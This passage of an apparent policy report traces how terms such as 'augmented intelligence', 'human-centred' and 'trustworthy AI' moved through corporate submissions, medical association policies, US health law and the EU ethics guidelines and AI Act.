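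Design research supplied another version. Donald Norman and Stephen Draper popularised "user-centred" design in a 1986 book, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard on human-centred design in 1999. Under its 2010 successor, ISO 9241-210, a design team should study how people will use a product, specify what they need, produce designs and test them against those needs. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a product can affect people who never use it. In the hospital example, the team would consider the patient as well as the radiologist. The standard is voluntary, but it does at least assign these tasks to a particular group, the design team.

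The companies used looser language in their 2016 submissions. Microsoft wanted technologies to be "people-centered by design", and IBM recommended a "people-centered" redesign. Microsoft also called for social scientists to work with engineers throughout development, which resembles the older design practice. But neither company used the phrase to commit to testing with the people affected.

Google started its People + AI Research team in July 2017, describing its subject as "people-centric" AI, and its designers were soon writing about "human-centered machine learning". In March 2018 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then also a chief scientist at Google Cloud, argued for "human-centered A.I." in the *New York Times*. A year later she became co-director of Stanford's new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. As her career shows, the same person may work in both business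 and academia, so it can be misleading to ask which of the two a term came from.

### Principles across many organisations

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents setting out AI principles, most of them from after 2016, for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, professional associations and non-profit organisations. The researchers grouped related ideas under 11 principles and counted the documents that covered each one, so a document could count towards "responsibility" without containing the phrase "responsible AI".

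No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility appeared in 60 and trust in only 28, despite its prominence in the European guidelines.

Jobin and her colleagues found that organisations often referred to responsible AI but rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Those that named a responsible party chose different ones, including developers, designers, institutions and whole industries. Some also disagreed about whether AI itself could be held accountable.

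In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Daniel Schiff and colleagues compared 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. They recorded which of 25 ethical topics each document covered and in how much depth. Governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did, engaged more with law and regulation, and involved more outsiders in the drafting.

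That fits the critics' picture of companies that prefer ethics to binding rules. A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that a company usually writes principles for its own staff and customers, while a government may be planning legislation and so has more reason to discuss law. Both studies cover the period before the EU proposed its AI Act, so neither can show what companies have said since.

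### One company's language over ten years

A newer study, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), covers a single company over a longer period. Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted how often words were used each year, treating variants such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one word. They also read the articles and research papers that mentioned ethics.

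The yearly counts for four of the words, from Wilfley and colleagues, are as follows.

| Word | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Responsible | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

OpenAI hardly used "trustworthy" on its website until 2023, four years after the expert group published its guidelines. The website is therefore very unlikely to be the source of the guidelines' title, whatever influence the company later had on European law.

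The steep rise after 2022 is harder to interpret because these are raw counts, and OpenAI may have published more text after it released ChatGPT. Comparing the words with each other gives a rough check. For every 100 uses of "safe", there were about five of "trustworthy" in 2022 and seven in 2024, while "responsible" fell from about eight to four. The 2022 counts are tiny, so these ratios are unreliable, but they suggest that much of the apparent rise in "trustworthy" and "responsible" came from OpenAI writing more, or at least writing more about safety.

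Reading the texts also matters, because a count doesn't show how a word is used. Wilfley and colleagues found 143 uses of "policy" in 2017, well before OpenAI wrote much about government. Most of these came from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. In that field, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. The article with the most mentions of "ethics" was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

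OpenAI's vocabulary varied with its audience. Variants of "ethics" appeared in 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) but in 31 of the 180 research publications (17.2%). Two of the three publications that used these words most, including the 2020 paper *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, had co-authors from outside the company. A count of web pages could therefore miss what a company's employees write with academics, and it does not cover what lobbyists tell officials in private.

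The three researchers conclude that OpenAI has engaged in significant ethics washing. Their counts show that it preferred to talk about safety and risk, but not that this language replaced a binding rule. The researchers recommend comparing such statements with what companies do, and OpenAI with other firms, since one firm's habits may not be typical.

### Dates, counts and copied text

First-use dates are most useful for ruling out possible origins of a word. They cannot easily establish who started a trend, because an earlier example may always turn up. Kelly's article, for example, is an earlier source for IBM's "augmented intelligence" than the company's 2016 response. Counts can show how far a word has spread and which organisations favour it, but not where each organisation got it. A government that uses a word two years after a company did may have taken it from the company, from the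 company's own sources, or from an engineer who had been using it since the 1990s.

The organisations behind the 2016 submissions were also in contact with each other. Microsoft's researchers spoke at White House workshops on AI around the time of the consultation and helped to organise one of them. All respondents answered the same list of questions. Similar wording would therefore be expected even if nobody had persuaded anyone else.

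Long passages are better evidence of copying than single words, because two people are unlikely to write the same long sentence independently, and the dates of the documents show who wrote it first. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared lobbyists' papers with the amendments that members of the European Parliament had proposed to the General Data Protection Regulation. It found sentences that members had copied almost word for word from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, though a copied amendment may never become law.

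No one seems to have compared the vocabulary of the 2016 submissions with that of the AI policy papers that followed. Such a comparison should probably search for "cognitive computing" before "augmented intelligence", because many people were already talking about augmenting human abilities, while IBM had adopted "cognitive" as its own term and asked the government to use it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States later regulated "artificial intelligence", the term Rometty disliked.

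## "Augmented intelligence" from IBM to American health law

Readers can trace the term "augmented intelligence" from one document to the next in American medicine because the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organisation of physicians, footnoted it.

### The footnote in Report 41

In June 2018 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates, where state medical associations and specialty societies vote, adopted the association's first policy on AI. That October the association's chief executive sent the policy and the report behind it, Report 41 of the Board of Trustees, to the National Science Foundation (Madara, 2018). The board wrote that in health care "a more appropriate term is 'augmented intelligence'". It quoted "a technology company" that had told the White House in 2016 it was "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence' rather than 'artificial intelligence'".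 The text does not name the company, but the report's third reference is IBM Research's response to the White House consultation.

The board did name the American College of Radiology when it quoted another response to the same consultation. It may have been reluctant to base a medical policy on a vendor's slogan, though it gave no reason. At a 2017 meeting, all seven AMA councils also held a joint session with experts from IBM Watson and HumanDx, a project that combines doctors' opinions on difficult cases with machine learning. The board did not record whether anyone discussed terminology. Still, the quotation and the reference show that the AMA knew of IBM's argument when it chose the term.

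The board also drew on a bill introduced in Congress in December 2017 that distinguished general AI, which would match people across all mental tasks, from narrow AI, which handles specific ones. Experts had told a House subcommittee that general AI was decades away, so the board concluded that existing tools were narrow AI "that augments human intelligence".

This doesn't follow, because a narrow system can still act alone. In April 2018, two months before the delegates voted, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The task is very narrow, but the program gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

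The AMA also made the term more specific. In its 2017 principles, IBM promised human control without specifying which human. Report 41 tied augmentation to "human clinical decision making", and the AMA's press release referred to an "irreplaceable human clinician". In a November 2024 policy, published in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the delegates required points at which a "qualified human" could intervene in clinical decisions. They defined that person as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. Physicians have sincere reasons to want this, but they also have a professional interest in keeping software, or other staff using software, from taking over their work.

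### The World Medical Association

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national associations to which the AMA belongs, took up the term next. The WMA (2019) called augmented intelligence "a more appropriate term" in health care, the same phrase the AMA had used. Both associations also called AI "a transformative set of tools" and warned that three data points could be enough to identify a patient. Given these similarities, the WMA probably drew on the AMA's text, which is older.

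The WMA argued that developers usually know most about a system's risks, so developers and those who require doctors to use a system must be liable for harm from malfunctions or inaccurate output. In the earlier example of the scan reader, the vendor and possibly the hospital would be liable, but not the radiologist. The WMA did not take this position from Report 41, which contained only a promise to explore liability.

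The federation withdrew this statement in October 2025. In its replacement, the WMA (2025) emphasised "augmented" even more, explaining that the word reinforces "the physician's role as the final decision-maker" and helps doctors lobby policymakers. It also called for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician, rather than just any user, must review AI output before it affects a patient's care. But the WMA dropped the sentence making developers liable. It held that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", while legal liability should be shared among developers, physicians and health care organisations in proportion to their roles.

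The same federation used the same term in two statements that assigned liability differently. If "augmented" by itself pushed blame towards doctors, the 2019 statement should have done so too. The later text fits a weaker claim, that doctors who insist on the final say will find it harder to refuse final responsibility. Two statements are too few to test that claim, and neither binds a court.

### The Cures Act exclusion

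The most important American statute on the subject, the 21st Century Cures Act, is older than any of these policies. Congress passed it in December 2016, and it removed some clinical software from the FDA's control. The AMA adopted "augmented intelligence" 18 months later, so its policy cannot have influenced the law.

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease can count as one. The developer may then have to submit evidence before selling it, and must report serious malfunctions afterwards. The Cures Act excludes a piece of software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

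1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

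The independent review condition resembles the idea of augmentation, but it requires more than a person's sign-off. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, how well it performed and what data they used. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition, because the professional probably won't have time for a review.

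However, the FDA may regulate a product even if it only augments a doctor's judgment. It regulates the hospital's scan reader because the software analyses an image, even if the radiologist makes every decision herself. A different program might use her written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against that program, provided it meets the other conditions. If the program also measured something in the scan, the FDA would regulate it.

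The term "professional" is also broader in the law than in the AMA's usage. The FDA includes nurses, pharmacists, dentists, physical therapists and technologists, among others. The AMA later insisted on a physician, but this exclusion still does not require one.

One weakness is that the review condition depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. A developer doesn't have to prove that busy doctors actually review the recommendations, and the research that Green collected on human oversight suggests that many would review them badly. Congress did allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return software to FDA control, after a public comment period, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

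### IBM's lobbying

IBM had wanted such an exclusion for years. *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015), a Bloomberg report in the Star Tribune, described the company's two-year campaign to keep Watson largely free of FDA oversight. IBM argued that Watson was not a device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials. Eric Topol, a genomics professor who used Watson in his research, said there was less need for regulation because doctors make the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, disagreed and wanted clinical trials for these products too.

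Topol made essentially the argument that critics fear the word "augmented" will encourage, but he made it without using the word, and the reporter credited the argument to him rather than to IBM.

Other companies and politicians also wanted the change. Citeline's *Bipartisan House Bill Introduced To Curb FDA Health IT Oversight* describes an earlier bill that the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced in October 2013 with support from both parties. The bill would have limited FDA oversight to products posing a potential risk to human health. When Congress was about to pass the Cures Act, the industry's lobbyists were "delighted", according to Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*.

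A 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT found that IBM had pressed lawmakers to keep Watson from being regulated as a medical device, according to a summary in Fierce Healthcare. IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying on all subjects between 2013 and June 2017, and said that only a fraction of this went on health software. After the law passed, eight IBM employees were registered to lobby on the rules for decision-support software while the FDA was preparing its guidance.

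IBM did not get everything it wanted. The law exempts software from FDA regulation only if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. This requirement can be hard for machine learning systems to meet, because even their developers may be unable to explain fully how a system reached its answer. A company that says "the doctor decides" must therefore give the doctor enough information to evaluate the recommendation, or else face FDA regulation.

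This is fairly good evidence that companies helped remove a duty from software developers, but it doesn't isolate IBM's contribution, and it is poor evidence that the term "augmented intelligence" contributed. IBM's campaign had begun by about 2013, before the company's known uses of the term, and the exclusion does not contain it. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022, so the main beneficiaries today are other companies.

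### A duty that moved in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave the professional a single, specific answer instead of a list of options. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that critics, one of whom now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought the agency was adding conditions that Congress had not written. The FDA has since relaxed its interpretation.

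The FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends a single option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing" because the agency kept its statement that software giving a specific output or directive fails the condition on recommendations.

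The statute's wording has not changed, and such a program still seems to be a device under it. In practice, the FDA does not currently hold the developer to its requirements, though it could reverse this policy without asking Congress. The doctor's task may also have become harder, because a program that gives her a single recommendation instead of a list of antibiotics to compare leaves her to think of the alternatives herself.

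The exclusion also leaves open who pays when a patient is harmed. The patient can still sue the doctor for malpractice and try to sue the developer under state law. Excluded software is more exposed to state claims than some regulated devices, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many such claims about devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review. But the patient will have no FDA review to draw on for evidence. In many states, a drug or device manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, and a software developer might argue for the same treatment.

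### Physicians in charge, but without new liability

The AMA has used the language of augmentation to argue that physicians should keep control of clinical decisions, but it has not concluded that they should be liable for every error. In 2019 it adopted a policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry suitable insurance.

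When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed rules against discrimination in health programmes, the AMA supported a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but strongly opposed making physicians newly liable for it. Despite this opposition, the department's 2024 rule requires physicians, hospitals and others to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by these tools and reduce the resulting harm. The department called them "patient care decision support tools" and did not adopt "augmented intelligence", the term for which the AMA was the main advocate in medicine.

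Physicians can demand the final say and resist liability without contradiction if liability is supposed to follow knowledge and not just authority. A radiologist may be able to reject an AI system's result but lack the information to see that it is wrong. The AMA also points out that an employed physician may have to use a system because her hospital requires it.

The association warns its members that they remain responsible for selecting and using augmented intelligence tools properly, as they are with other medical products, and that pleading ignorance of how a system works will probably weaken their defence. A doctor could face a claim for using a tool on the wrong kind of patient or choosing one with no evidence of clinical validation, and might one day face a claim for failing to use AI. Much will depend on the standard of care, which is what a competent physician in the same field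 would have done. That standard is likely to change as the tools improve.

The 2019 policy leaves a gap, though, because its most explicit demand on developers concerns autonomous systems. The radiologist's scan reader only advises her, so if it misleads her in a way she could not have detected, she has to rely on the general principle about knowledge and prevention. The WMA's first statement would have covered her case because it applied to AI developers generally.

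In AMA documents, "augmented intelligence" often simply means AI, and the AMA no longer seems to use "augmented" to separate advisory systems from autonomous ones. Its rule on autonomous systems is part of a policy called "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care". It also has a policy on "augmented intelligence" in insurers' review of claims, in which it complains that machines are deciding with too little human involvement.

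### Insurers and the clinician who decides

Insurers' use of AI has led to some of the clearest American rules about human decision-makers. The AMA was alarmed by cases in which software affected whether an insurer would pay for care. It cites ProPublica's reporting that Cigna, a large insurer, denied 300,000 claims in two months with the help of such a tool, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each claim. In 2023, patients sued UnitedHealthcare and Humana, alleging that the insurers had used a model to wrongly deny care to elderly and disabled people, and kept using it despite knowing that 90% of its denials were faulty.

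California's SB 1120, which took effect in 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide that care isn't medically necessary. Maryland's HB 820, enacted in 2025, requires insurers to ensure that AI does not replace the role of a health care provider in these decisions and that the software bases its determinations on the patient's own clinical information, not solely on group data.

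Both state laws preserve the idea that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them, but neither uses the AMA's term "augmented intelligence", though other statutes may. Legislators instead wrote "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". California's wording, like the FDA's, also allows professionals other than physicians to decide.

These laws place the duty on the insurer, as the organisation using the AI, and state regulators can enforce it. Developers have no duty under these laws unless they also carry out the reviews. State insurance laws generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers with insurance through their jobs.

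A requirement for a human decision can also become a formality. In ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors signed the denials but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Under AMA policy, a person should examine the patient's records before an insurer denies care. A regulator could test compliance by checking whether the reviewer opened the file and how long she spent on it, since a signature alone is weak evidence that she examined the records.

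### A draft that sorts systems by autonomy

The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill posted in 2026, goes further than any of these laws in assigning responsibility according to what an AI system does. It would allow a company to hold a licence as a health care provider and deliver care through AI. The bill comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that brings state legislators together with businesses and publishes model bills for states to copy.

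The drafters divide systems into four types.

| Type of AI | What it does | Does it need a licence? | Who would answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives information but suggests no clinical action | No | Whoever is responsible under existing law |
| Advisory | Suggests diagnoses or treatments and leaves the decision to a clinician or patient | Only for critical or time-sensitive conditions, if people use it as a substitute for clinical judgement | The clinician, when the tool only advises her; the company, if it needs a licence |
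| Supervised autonomous | Carries out care while a licensed professional can intervene | Usually, with an exception for some preventive care | The licensed company, but the supervising professional still answers for her own conduct |
| Fully autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without supervision of each case | Always | The licensed company |

For ordinary advisory tools, this resembles the Cures Act. The clinician keeps "independent authority and responsibility" for the decision and for carrying it out. For autonomous care, the company would have a provider's relationship with the patient, which would bring a professional duty and civil liability. Its service would have to meet the standard of a reasonable human professional in the same specialty. The company would also need malpractice insurance, and the drafters suggest coverage of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total.

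Liability is harder to assign for supervised systems. The drafters do not explain how a court should divide blame between the company and a professional who could have intervened but didn't, leaving the question to contracts and general negligence law. Elish would expect a moral crumple zone in this situation.

If a licensed company ran the scan reader without a radiologist and missed the tumour, the patient could sue the company without having to find a doctor to blame. But new licences would normally be provisional for at least two years, and during that time, if the company was in substantial compliance with the Act, damages for losses such as pain and suffering would be capped at an amount chosen by each state. The cap would not apply to gross negligence or worse, and the patient could still recover all her medical costs and lost earnings.

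She might have trouble proving what went wrong. The company would have to keep a record of each version of its system for only two years, and the record would not have to include components the company cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model. A laboratory that only developed the model would not need a licence, so the main defendant would be the company that offered the service.

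ALEC's drafters and the AMA both want the company behind an autonomous system to carry insurance and answer for failures, but they disagree about who should be allowed to practise. The AMA wants a physician to be able to intervene, with few exceptions. The drafters write that oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", and would give clinicians only four of the nine seats on the advisory board.

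Under this draft, the difference between "advisory" and "autonomous" could decide who is liable. A company would therefore have a reason to call its product advisory, avoid the licence and leave responsibility with the clinician. The draft partly addresses this problem. For critical and time-sensitive conditions, it would also take into account how a company represents a tool and whether people reasonably rely on it in place of their own judgement. A disclaimer telling doctors to use their judgement would therefore not necessarily make a tool advisory.

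The draft uses "augmented" in its name for the new type of provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", but never defines the word, and deleting it would change nobody's duties. In June 2026 ALEC's website still presented the bill as a draft. Even if ALEC adopts it, the bill would bind no one until a state legislature passed it, and no state can exempt a product from federal device law.

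## The European ethics guidelines and the AI Act: what changed between drafts

In Europe, two of the four terms did enter a statute. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. Five years earlier, the European Commission's expert group had built its ethics guidelines around the same two ideas. The origins of the guidelines are unusually well documented, because the group published a draft before the final version and several members have described the writing process.

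### The expert group

The Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from 28 countries. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With business associations included, they counted 26, half the group, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI listed its members in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The list suggests a slightly smaller business presence, with about 18 people from companies, investment firms and consultancies, and five from business associations. Another 18 worked at universities or research institutes. The counts may differ because some members had several affiliations and others are hard to classify. Business did not have a majority on either count.

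Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, still thought industry dominated the group. She told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect present three times, through its own AI expert, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

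Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), she stresses that the members adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. However, consensus also makes it easier for a determined minority to keep a sentence out of the text, a drawback she does not discuss.

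The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had to produce a draft by the end of the year. It published the draft on 18 December, and the public had until 1 February to comment, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group received more than 500 comments and met nine times in all before the final version appeared on 8 April 2019. It had hoped to test its checklist on real systems first but ran out of time, so organisations tested it later that year.

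### From the December draft to the April text

The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that covered fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles together. Smuha reports that many commenters thought this confused ethics with law and, at worst, seemed to invite ethics washing. The group assigned a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion, and the final definition requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

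This was an improvement, because a company can no longer meet the definition by offering good intentions in place of legal compliance. But the final guidelines assume compliance without explaining what the law requires, and give advice only on the other two components.

The group also reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. For example, it combined robustness with safety, and privacy with data governance. The only new heading was societal and environmental well-being. The group also dropped one of the draft's five ethical principles, "beneficence" (doing good), which Smuha lists among the most disputed points.

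The draft discussed accountability mainly in terms of remedies. It mentioned no-fault insurance, finding out who was to blame, and reconciliation without payment. If a system wrongly refused to reimburse someone's medicine, money might be enough, but a victim of discrimination might need an explanation and an apology as much as money. The draft checklist began with the question "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" and left each organisation to answer it.

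A footnote in the draft guidelines sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy and assigned responsibility for the two simplest levels to the developer, whose assumptions are built into the program. It did not assign responsibility for the more autonomous systems, where the question is harder. The final guidelines dropped this scale and described different degrees of human involvement instead.

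The final text, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, requires organisations to have "mechanisms" to ensure responsibility and accountability before and after a system is developed and used. Smuha lists four topics under the accountability heading: auditability, reducing and reporting harm, trade-offs, and redress. Auditing and reporting are useful additions because an outsider can check whether an organisation does them. But neither version settles who should pay a patient whose tumour the scan reader missed, and the final text drops the one passage that placed responsibility on developers.

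### The red lines

The most bitter dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should be allowed to develop or deploy. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define them. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is.

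According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to remove the term from the document altogether. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed and had worked to present AI in a favourable light. Digitaleurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

The published texts support part of this account. The phrase "red lines" is absent from the December draft, so the group must have removed it before the public saw anything. The draft instead has a section on "critical concerns" that covers the same four subjects. In a note above it, the group acknowledges that members could not agree on how serious these concerns were. In the section on autonomous weapons, the group even mentions that they might reduce collateral damage. The April text kept the four subjects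 near the end, as examples of concerns.

The final guidelines still contained some non-negotiable ethical principles, although Metzinger concluded that they did not. Smuha quotes a passage under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an organisation should not develop or use the system in that form. Metzinger did lose something valuable, however, because a developer can always argue that its product respects human dignity, whereas it is much harder to deny that a system scores citizens.

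The December draft discussed long-term risks, including artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in, so the dispute did not simply set industry against ethicists. The journalists exaggerate slightly when they write that the section disappeared completely. A short paragraph on longer-term concerns survived, with the examples moved to a footnote that also records that many members thought them unrealistic.

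Smuha says the members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting. According to her, the disagreements on the most controversial points were often not between business and everyone else. She was defending a process she had coordinated, but the details partly support her account. Academics fought to remove the long-term risks, and a company employee helped write the red lines.

Haggstrom (2019) is a blog post by a Swedish mathematician who worked with Metzinger on late passages that the group did not adopt. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with him that industry uses ethical debate to gain time.

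Klöver and Fanta offer some evidence of delay. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Digitaleurope had no reason to object, since it saw little need for stricter laws.

However, the delay was short. In June 2019 the group published its policy recommendations, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting. According to Smuha, the group asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and checks before use for systems with a significant effect on people's lives. The group's industry members signed the recommendations, even if industry had hoped that voluntary ethics would make binding rules unnecessary.

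### Did industry invent "trustworthy AI"?

Metzinger's broader claim is that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*). In extracts from the same 2019 article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he says the narrative's real purpose is to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for a large investment strategy.

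The group's own writing confirms that governments as well as companies had an interest in marketing AI. In its December draft, the group aimed to develop "a unique brand of AI" and hoped that ethics would generate trust among users and so speed up adoption. The draft used the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", echoing the "made in Europe" of the Commission's strategy.

The claim that industry invented the idea has less support. Companies called AI trustworthy before the group did, but engineers had applied the word to computer systems long before that. Freiman tried to trace the source of "trustworthy AI" and could not, though he connects its popularity with the group's first draft.

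Gry Hasselbalch, another member of the group, provides the best evidence of how the title came about. *Culture by design* (Hasselbalch, 2020) reports that the work was originally called "Trusted AI". The members changed this to "Trustworthy AI" after deciding that it was not enough for people to trust the technology, and that developers had to build it to deserve that trust.

The working title could have come from IBM, which used "trusted AI" for its own software and had an employee, Francesca Rossi, in the group, though nobody has documented a link. The group then changed "trusted" to "trustworthy", which sets a higher standard for developers because advertising alone can make people trust a product without making it worthy of that trust.

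The draft's footnotes show that the group took the guidelines' five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by Floridi. Its authors also included Dignum, Rossi and Raja Chatila, and all four were members of the group. AI4People had condensed six earlier sets of principles. One came from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. The others came from a conference of AI researchers, a Canadian university, IEEE, an EU ethics committee and a committee of the British House of Lords. Four of the five principles had been standard in medical ethics for decades.

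Industry contributed to the guidelines but did not invent the concept they define. The group itself developed the three components and the seven requirements, and governments took up the phrase widely only afterwards. Smuha notes that several of the group's members also sat on the OECD's expert group, which adopted the concept for its principles a month later.

Metzinger's later remarks are also more favourable than the "bedtime story" line suggests. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained that its few ethicists had been a "fig leaf", but they praised the Commission for keeping its emphasis on trustworthiness. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about universities, Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right and said that trustworthy technology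 could be Europe's selling point. He seems to object mainly to marketing the idea without enforceable limits.

### Which requirements became law

The European Commission has said that the concept of trustworthiness and the seven requirements guided its work on legislation. Its White Paper on AI, from February 2020, reported that feedback on the guidelines had shown that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission proposed binding rules on all three, but only for high-risk AI.

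Metzinger and Coeckelbergh disliked that restriction and predicted that harmful products could enter Europe by avoiding the "high-risk" label. They also complained that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the group's final results. The restriction survived in the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and it largely determines what legal force the seven requirements have.

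The following table shows their position in the Act as adopted in 2024. Unless it indicates otherwise, the binding duties concern high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the guidelines | What became binding | Who has the duty | What stayed voluntary or outside the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design for oversight (Article 14); competent people to carry it out (Article 26) | Provider; deployer | Oversight of most other systems |
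| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | The same measures for most other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training and test data (Article 10); suitable input data, where the deployer controls it (Article 26) | Provider; deployer | Privacy itself, which data protection law already covers |
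| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); telling people about chatbots and deepfakes, whatever the risk level (Article 50) | Provider; for Article 50, provider or deployer | Explaining most decisions made with lower-risk systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (Article 10); accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) | Provider | Diverse design teams and consulting the people affected |
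| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little, apart from reporting serious environmental harm (Article 73) | Provider | Nearly everything, through codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Quality management, including staff responsibilities (Article 17); assessment before sale (Article 43); reporting serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Provider; deployer | Ethics boards; compensation, which is left to other law |

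Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including one to document energy use. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so many of the obligations in the table do not yet apply.

Most of the requirements therefore gained some legal force, which counts against the view that the guidelines were only a way to avoid regulation. But the law is much narrower than the guidelines, which were meant for every AI system. A company whose product is not high-risk can still ignore most of the requirements.

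The Act gives most of the duties to the provider, probably more because of EU product law than because of the guidelines. Risk management, technical documentation, quality management and assessment before sale are all familiar from EU laws on products such as medical devices and machinery, which put the main burden on the manufacturer. The Commission used that model for AI, while the expert group helped to decide which subjects the Act would cover.

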